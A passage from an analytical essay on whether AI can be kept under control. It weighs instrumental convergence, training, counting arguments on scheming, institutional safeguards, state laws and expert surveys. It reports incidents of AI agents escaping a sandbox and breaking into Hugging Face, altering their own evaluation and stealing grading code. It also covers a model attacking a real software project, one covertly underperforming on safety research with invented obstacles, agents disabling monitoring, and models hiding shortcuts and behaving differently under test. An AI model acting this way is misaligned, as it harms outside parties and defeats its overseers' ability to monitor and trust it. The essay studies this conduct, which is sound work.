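The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that the coffee robot resembles anything real. She told Quanta Magazine, in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), that a person who goes to get someone a coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources first. Hinton had told the same magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realise it needs to survive. Mitchell's example shows that an intelligent agent can pursue a goal without going to extremes. But people also care about their friends, their reputation and staying out of prison, so their restraint doesn't show that a machine without these concerns would be restrained.

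The philosopher David Thorstad objects more precisely that Bostrom's argument supports the claim that power would be useful for many goals, but not the claim that AI systems would seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Very few people rob banks, even though more money would help almost everyone get what they want.

Thorstad applies the same objection to mathematical results. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many simple decision problems, most possible goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open. Thorstad argues that this falls far short of showing that AI would take over the world. The theorem also describes perfectly optimal behaviour for goals in general, whereas training produces imperfect systems with particular goals. Turner himself has become critical of many theoretical arguments for AI risk.

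In the coffee model, a robot that already succeeds 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point by seizing power. If the attempt has more than a 1% chance of making it fail, the robot does better to just fetch the coffee. Most tasks are like this, so even a machine with no guardrails usually has little reason to attempt anything drastic.

This reply is weaker when a system has an open-ended goal, which more resources always help it pursue, or when it could take control at little risk. A company may run millions of copies of a system, so even rare attempts to take control would matter. Thorstad's objection succeeds against the claim that catastrophe follows from almost any goal, but a developer still needs to know which goals a particular system has.

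In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) goes further and argues that people have defined the idea so vaguely that it may never have yielded a real prediction. Arepo, who is not an expert in the field, wants a framework based more on observation. The criticism applies to many loose uses of the term, but not to Russell's robot example, which fully specifies the robot's situation.

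### Why inspecting a network might make control easy

The second premise concerns training, which Belrose and Pope compare in *AI is easy to control* with the ways people influence each other. A parent or employer sees only what a person does and can respond only with rewards, punishments and arguments. A developer can read every weight in a network, and training adjusts the weights directly to improve the model's score.

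Developers can also run the same model thousands of times in invented situations, change one detail at a time and restore the original afterwards. Belrose thinks this alone would make AI easier to control than people. The pair expect models to learn human values early in training, because moral judgements appear throughout the text they learn from.

Critics often point to jailbreaks, requests worded to make a model ignore its safety training. Belrose and Pope reply that a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. That is a good reply to someone who fears that AI will pursue its own goals, since a jailbroken model is doing what a person asked, but it won't reassure a company whose model has helped a criminal.

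*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* argues that developers can have a model's weights without understanding them. A developer can print out a trillion numbers without learning what the model will do. Researchers may work out how these networks function, but their slow progress so far gives little assurance that they will do so before the systems become dangerous.

Belrose and Pope argue that training would remove an AI's secret plan even if nobody understood it. The parts of the network that held the plan could instead help improve the score, so training would gradually repurpose them. Byrnes objects, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, while thinking millions of other thoughts. Belrose is unconvinced by the comparison because brains learn by a different method.

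The disagreement depends on how a hidden aim affects the model's score in training. Training changes a weight only to the extent that the change would affect the score. If a hidden aim makes the model's answers slightly worse, training tends to weaken it. If the aim leads to exactly the same answers as the intended one, the score is the same for both. If it leads to higher scores, training strengthens it.

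*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training was effective at changing the model, as Belrose and Pope would expect, but it pushed the model towards hiding shortcuts rather than avoiding them.

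### Counting possible goals

Some pessimists argue that AI is likely to have bad goals simply because there are so many of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* explains the general pattern: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. Applied to AI, the argument is that a superintelligent system could have any of a vast number of goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with human survival.

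Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, examined an argument of this kind in a 2023 report on "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. Carlsmith thought there was about a 25% chance that training advanced, goal-directed systems with the methods of the time would produce schemers.

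In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network must answer 20 yes-or-no questions and is shown the correct answers to ten of them in training. There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to answer the other ten, and only one is entirely correct. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would get half of the new questions right on average. Real networks usually do far better because training favours some patterns over others. So counting the possible outcomes doesn't tell us which one training will produce.

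This refutes the simplest counting argument. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and agreed that arguments about scheming had received too little direct attention, though he expects experiments to be more informative than theory. He prefers a version that doesn't treat every goal as equally likely. He argues only that training could lead to scheming in many ways, so nobody should dismiss the possibility without a reason to think training avoids them.

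Other critics noted that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years finding methods that made them do so. That record is encouraging for problems researchers can see and repeatedly try to fix, but less so for a hidden goal, especially if the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again.

A small experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022 supports both sides. They trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned a goal that fitted the training levels but was not the one they intended. However, the mistaken goal was obviously close to the intended one rather than a random one, and moving the coin in a small fraction of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

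Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that current training methods would give a superintelligence alien goals, and that it would kill everyone in pursuing them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that an AI's motives might be alien, but argues that it could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. On this view, developers don't need to get every goal exactly right as long as the system behaves well whenever it has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, but that is hard to test beforehand.

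### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until recently, the best-known evidence of machines protecting themselves was poor. In July 2025 Hinton told an audience in London that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine pointed out that researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, had told a chatbot in such an experiment that it must achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a document explaining how it might copy itself. The test showed that a model might resist replacement when its instructions pushed it to do so, but not that it had a survival instinct.

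The incidents of July 2026 are harder to dismiss, because they involved real targets outside the developers' control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, five agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code from the company's research computers on 19 July.

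This fits the part of the first premise that Pinker and LeCun care about most. The agents showed no sign of wanting to rule anyone or to survive for its own sake. But they did seek access that nobody had given them, because it was useful for something else, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Arepo objects to explaining the attack by instrumental convergence. A narrower explanation is that training may have taught the agents that finding out how a grader works leads to better scores. Either way, the agents sought information and access for a particular purpose, and nothing suggests that they were trying to gain as much power as possible.

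That month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute reported no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

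The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that in replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

This result is a problem for one of Pinker's arguments. He argues that understanding people's intentions is part of intelligence, so it is absurd to imagine an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant by a request. He is right that capable models seldom misunderstand in this way. But a model can recognise that people would object to an action and still take it. Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation explains this, since a model can know what people want without being motivated to do it.

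Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined and stood by his view that most stories of AI doom are preposterous, including the one about the machine that turns people into paper clips. Both incidents happened during tests, so they count against the milder claim in his 2018 book that developers test and adjust AI like any other technology before using it. They don't refute his view of the doom stories.

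The third finding comes from OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), which reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. This involved no attack or sandbox. Staff saw it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as research to improve capabilities. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference.

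The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. Belrose and Pope could reasonably take this as some support for their claim that models pick up human values from text. But the model acted on those values secretly and against its instructions, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and the company has not found the exact cause. OpenAI had access to all of the network's weights throughout. This is the clearest evidence so far that such access doesn't guarantee control over a model's aims.

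### Did the agents do what people asked?

LeCun maintains that the agents did as they were asked and that only their containment failed. He told Fortune that the July break-in was "totally preventable" and that many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity (Constantin 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). The rival reading is that training had rewarded something OpenAI did not intend, such as high scores by any means, and that the agents pursued it.

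LeCun is clearly right about the enclosures, because agents in a well-built one would not have reached Hugging Face. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so OpenAI wanted some hacking. But it is hard to believe that anyone asked them to set up a message board or change the settings of their own evaluation. LeCun could reply that they were asked, in effect, to score well. He would then be conceding much of the rival reading, since OpenAI wanted the score to measure the agents' skill, and the agents treated the score itself as the goal.

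The two readings lead to different predictions:

| What researchers could do | If agents simply follow instructions | If training rewarded unintended aims |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly forbid agents to leave the enclosure | Attempts stop | Some attempts continue, perhaps in secret |
| Tell agents exactly how scoring works | Little effect on break-ins | Fewer break-ins, since there is less to find out |
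| Give the same instructions to versions of a model saved during training | Little change, once ability is taken into account | Misbehaviour grows as training rewards it |
| Ask agents afterwards what they did | Open and accurate reports | Omissions where honesty would cost them |

OpenAI's findings on safety research come closest to the third test. The matched tasks help separate willingness from ability, because a model that couldn't code would do badly under both descriptions. The performance gap between the two descriptions grew during reinforcement learning, which favours the view that training produced an aim nobody intended. The model also didn't disclose its poorer work, which supports the same view. But this was a different kind of misbehaviour from the Hugging Face break-in, so LeCun could be wrong about this case and still be right about the break-in.

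The institute's replay doesn't distinguish the readings as clearly. A model that attacks a real person's project may be pursuing an aim of its own, or it may be following the task so single-mindedly that it ignores the harm. An explicit order not to touch outside systems would be a better test than a statement that the target was real.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's test, which may mean that Anthropic's training has improved. But they also stated more often that they were in a test. As an invented example, suppose a model attacks in 40% of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, it will attack in 33% overall. If a later version suspects a test in 70% of runs, it will attack in only about 16% overall, even though it is just as willing to attack when it believes the situation is real. Researchers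 therefore need results from situations that models can't distinguish from ordinary use.

Better enclosures would prevent many attacks whichever reading is correct, so companies have good reason to follow LeCun's advice. But a year without another break-in would not show that he was right about the agents' aims, because the enclosures would also have held an agent that was looking for a way out.

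## The argument that institutions can keep AI under control

A secure enclosure works whatever the agent inside it is trying to do. Many people who are calm about AI apply the same reasoning to society's institutions. Boilers, aircraft and medicines have all killed people, and firms, regulators, insurers and courts made them much safer, though not perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have developed this argument most fully for AI, write in their guide that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

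### From capability to power

"AI as Normal Technology" separates intelligence from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. People in the Stone Age had much the same brains as people today, but they lacked the tools and knowledge to alter the planet's climate. A system's capability alone therefore doesn't determine how much power it has.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides the feared loss of control into two steps: increasingly capable systems gain power, then act against people's interests. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first. They accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but expect people to decide what each system can access and do.

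Circuit breakers and least privilege are two ways to keep AI under control. Companies can also audit a system before using it, make its actions reversible, and have simpler, more reliable AI oversee more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that specifying and supervising AI's work will become a large part of people's jobs, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines.

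They expect market forces to drive most of this, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. In their example, a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the clips, and its owner switches it off long before anyone trusts it with a more important job. Their best evidence is self-driving cars. They contrast Waymo with Cruise, and point to Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. The sample is small, though, and Tesla, which was also aggressive, faced lawsuits but had not failed when they wrote.

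### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect these controls to catch everything, so they want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Training a model to refuse to write fraudulent emails is of limited use, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work against fraudulent emails whether a person or an AI wrote them. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make a biological attack harder with or without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such defences to limit the damage from misaligned systems too.

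They reject "nonproliferation", which means using licences or bans on openly released models to limit who can have powerful AI. The techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so the restrictions would have to become harsher over time. If everyone depended on a few approved models, one flaw could affect everyone, as happened when worms spread between computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

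The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economic argument but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. Their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can give defenders a few extra months at most. For years, freely available software has been better than people at finding security flaws, and it has helped defenders more than attackers because defenders have better access to their own systems.

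The record for 2026 is less reassuring. By mid-November, organisations had recorded over 100,000 software vulnerabilities, more than twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. This implies that roughly twice as many flaws were exploited. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Infosecurity Magazine's November article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* described a critical review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws, which found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers.

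Some resilience policies, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, make sense whatever one believes about superintelligence, but the case for others depends on that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that encouraging open models would make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend such policies only cautiously.

Their confidence in governments has limits too. In slides about the original essay, Narayanan summed up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track" (Knight First Amendment Institute). In the reply to Thompson, they call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming" and blame the federal government's struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate its agencies. This is a serious problem for the argument, because resilience requires many more public bodies to act competently than a ban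 does.

### Aviation and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor cite aviation as a success. Airlines and manufacturers once competed at the expense of safety, as mining and steamboat companies had, until regulation made unsafe practices expensive. When AI came to aviation, regulators held it to the existing safety standards. They accept that social media turned out worse. The table compares the two industries with AI development on four conditions that seem to have mattered.

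| Condition | Aviation | Social media | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | Crashes are public, and investigators usually find the cause | Researchers still dispute what harm the platforms cause | Some are public, but many happen inside companies |
| Time to learn | About a century | Platforms had billions of users before most regulation | Months between generations of models |
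| Few companies | A few large manufacturers | A few large platforms | A few leaders, with open models months behind |
| Liability | Airlines and manufacturers pay for crashes | US law largely shields platforms from liability for users' posts | Courts have yet to decide |

Social media shows that having only a few companies to regulate is not enough. Visible failures and liability probably matter more, since a company has little reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace to it.

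Even aviation's regulators can fail. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after automatic software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The US regulator had delegated much of the safety certification to Boeing and grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. Institutions were eventually able to get the problem fixed because each crash was limited in scale and regulators could keep the aircraft on the ground.

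### Objections to each premise

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had granted them, which is evidence against the premise that people decide how much power a system receives. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face.

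Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that resilience worked. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and the agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But Hugging Face is a technology company with skilled engineers. A school or small hospital might not have noticed the intrusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count such organisations as poorly defended.

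Competition threatens the premise that companies will keep control for commercial reasons. Kolt (2024) argues that leading laboratories are under pressure to outpace their rivals and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident by *p*. If the accident would do harm worth *H* and the company would pay for a share *s* of it, the safeguard is profitable only if:

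*c* < *p* × *s* × *H*

A safeguard that costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident by two percentage points would prevent $40 million of expected harm, so society should want it. A company that would have to pay for all the harm will keep the safeguard, but one that would pay for only a tenth will drop it, because the safeguard reduces its expected damages by just $4 million. A company that drops it before its rivals do can also charge less or move faster.

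Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are an old problem with a known solution, which is to raise *s* through liability, inspections and standards. This is a good reply for ordinary accidents but a weaker one for the largest, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, however large its legal liability. They recognise a version of this problem, that a very large company might bring down civilisation along with itself, and answer that society should avoid concentrating so much power in one company.

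Institutions also need time to learn from accidents. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, argues that governments can't wait until transformative AI exists to build the capacity to oversee it, because doing so takes years. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires audits from 2028. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about thirtyfold before that requirement takes effect. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption to give institutions time, but slow adoption delays only the risks that come from customers' use of AI.

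Institutions can learn from near misses as well as disasters. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), some security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 American reactor accident. The Hugging Face break-in did far less damage than many accidents that have changed laws, yet within four months California had ordered a review of its AI law and sued OpenAI. That is fast for a government, though neither step has yet changed what developers must do.

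Learning from accidents does not help if the first serious one does irreversible harm. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that losing control of powerful AI could permanently disempower humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show its true probability to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. They also rely on several layers of defence, and regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can test for.

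The value of layers depends on how independent they are. If four layers each fail 10% of the time, independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If there is also a 1% chance that a single cause disables all of them, the chance of total failure rises to just over 1%, about a hundred times as much. An AI system that can interfere with its own monitoring could be such a cause. OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (reported in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI discovered this before it led to a disaster, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the agents' ability to disable monitoring weakens the assumption that the layers fail independently.

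A developer may also use a powerful system internally before any regulator knows about it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but on a narrow reading it covers only models on the EU market, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) explains. The main model in the July break-in was an internal one that OpenAI said was not meant for release. OpenAI reported the break-in to EU regulators, but a model it released that month had also taken part. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a Ruby software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

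Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency rules and mandatory incident reports, which would help here, but their focus on deployment gives regulators little reason to inspect work inside AI laboratories.

### What the state laws require

Three US states have passed laws aimed at the most advanced AI developers. The federal government has opposed such laws out of concern about overregulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

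| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

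Only California's law has had a real test, the Hugging Face break-in, which it didn't cover. KQED reported that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state about it. LawAI notes that three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require serious harm to have happened already. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and other harms must reach 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a developer can't judge with confidence. LawAI recommends making developers report any autonomous cyberattack or escape from their controls, even if it does no harm. State officials are preparing their own recommendations under the governor's order.

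New York's deadline is shorter, but its definitions are similar. Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026) reports that loss of control counts as a critical incident there if it causes death or bodily injury, so a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in might again go unreported. Reports to the state are exempt from its public records law. The exemption may make companies more candid, but it means outsiders can't learn from the incidents the way pilots and engineers learn from published crash investigations.

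New York is still hiring the people who will enforce its law. The oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The registration duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of their yearly revenue. A fine that small barely raises *s* in the inequality above, though bad publicity may worry companies more.

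The Illinois audits, which Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), come closest to aviation's inspections, because a third party checks whether the developer follows its own framework. Nobody will know how rigorous the audits are until at least 2028.

### The lawsuits

The courts could make failure much more expensive still. In September a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. A state law in force since January removes an obvious defence by preventing defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But the suit also alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which may be hard to prove because the company took days to discover what its agents had done. OpenAI says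 the suit is completely without merit.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

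The suit also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion.

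If the complaint is accurate, the investigation has already uncovered information that had not been disclosed voluntarily. This is better evidence that an institution is working than a lawsuit being filed, which shows only that someone has made an accusation.

In a third suit, which goes much further, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on 12 November to freeze development of the most advanced models at five companies. No court had ruled on it when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the next day. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably call such a freeze extraordinary, since it would restrict companies over harms that have mostly not happened.

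### Outside assessors

Companies have also begun to give outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

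The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR has access because Anthropic invited it. METR's heavily redacted study of the pace of Anthropic's research shows both the value and the limits of such access.

Assessors also depend on employees who will speak frankly. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. One of them said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three said they feared that the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement.

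### Proposals to pace development

Developers could slow down if institutions need more time. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

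Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to manipulate and misses much of what makes models capable. He said relying on it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. This objection is important because OpenAI saw its model's covert underperformance grow during reinforcement learning.

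Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier voluntary promises to pause if they approached certain danger thresholds, according to an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, cited by KQED. An agreement among competitors would reduce each company's fear of falling behind, but it could be illegal. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four developers in September, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the developers' leaders already amounted to an unlawful agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Governments could remove the legal obstacle and enforce the limits themselves, but requiring a licence to build more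 capable AI would be close to the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

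## What experts and forecasters say about losing control

How much governments should restrict AI depends partly on how likely people are to lose control of it. Informed people disagree about that likelihood even more than they disagree about AI timelines. In one study, the typical worried participant initially put the risk of catastrophe 250 times as high as the typical sceptic did.

### Tools and agents

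*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their opinions fell into two clusters. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They think that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

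Many respondents hold opinions from both clusters. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. These views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

Field also asked how well people knew some terms from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning. The table shows the share of people who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

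| Term | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (a basic idea in machine learning theory) | 43% | 26% |
| Logistic regression (a standard statistical method) | 2% | 0% |

Field's abstract reports that 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, that figure is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well.

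People who knew AI safety terms were less likely to see AI as a tool. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AI to be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The people most worried about AI knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

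Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. When Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and an ordinary news story, opinions hardly changed. However, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people finished it.

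Field's survey had a response rate of about 10%. Fewer than a dozen respondents were safety researchers, and most of those researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study. The survey is therefore better evidence about which opinions go together than about how common they are.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey with a question about control. They asked 2,704 researchers to assume that machines would one day surpass people at every task, and to estimate the chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 9%.

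The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. If nine people say 5% and one says 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 9.5%. The choice between mean and median also affects the apparent trend. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9% while the median stayed at 5%, so a journalist could accurately report either that concern had dropped by about a third or that it had not changed.

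Each researcher also answered one of three more specific questions, assigned at random.

| What might cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

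The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. But the doubled median exaggerates the effect. Many people answer in round numbers, so a shift of four percentage points in the last column was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

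Some other answers from the same survey are more comforting. Researchers rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median researcher thought only one of them, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. More than half attributed people's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But 54% called Russell's worry, that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

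Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others stayed away for the same reason, the survey overstates concern. For example, if researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 17%, instead of the reported 38%. That is a large correction, but about one researcher in six would still see a serious risk of an extremely bad outcome.

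In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, without suggesting any particular danger. Only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that researchers mostly aren't. That goes too far, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of respondents to the same survey expected more benefits than risks and only 9% expected the reverse, but someone who expects more benefits can also believe there is a small chance of disaster.

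### Newer surveys

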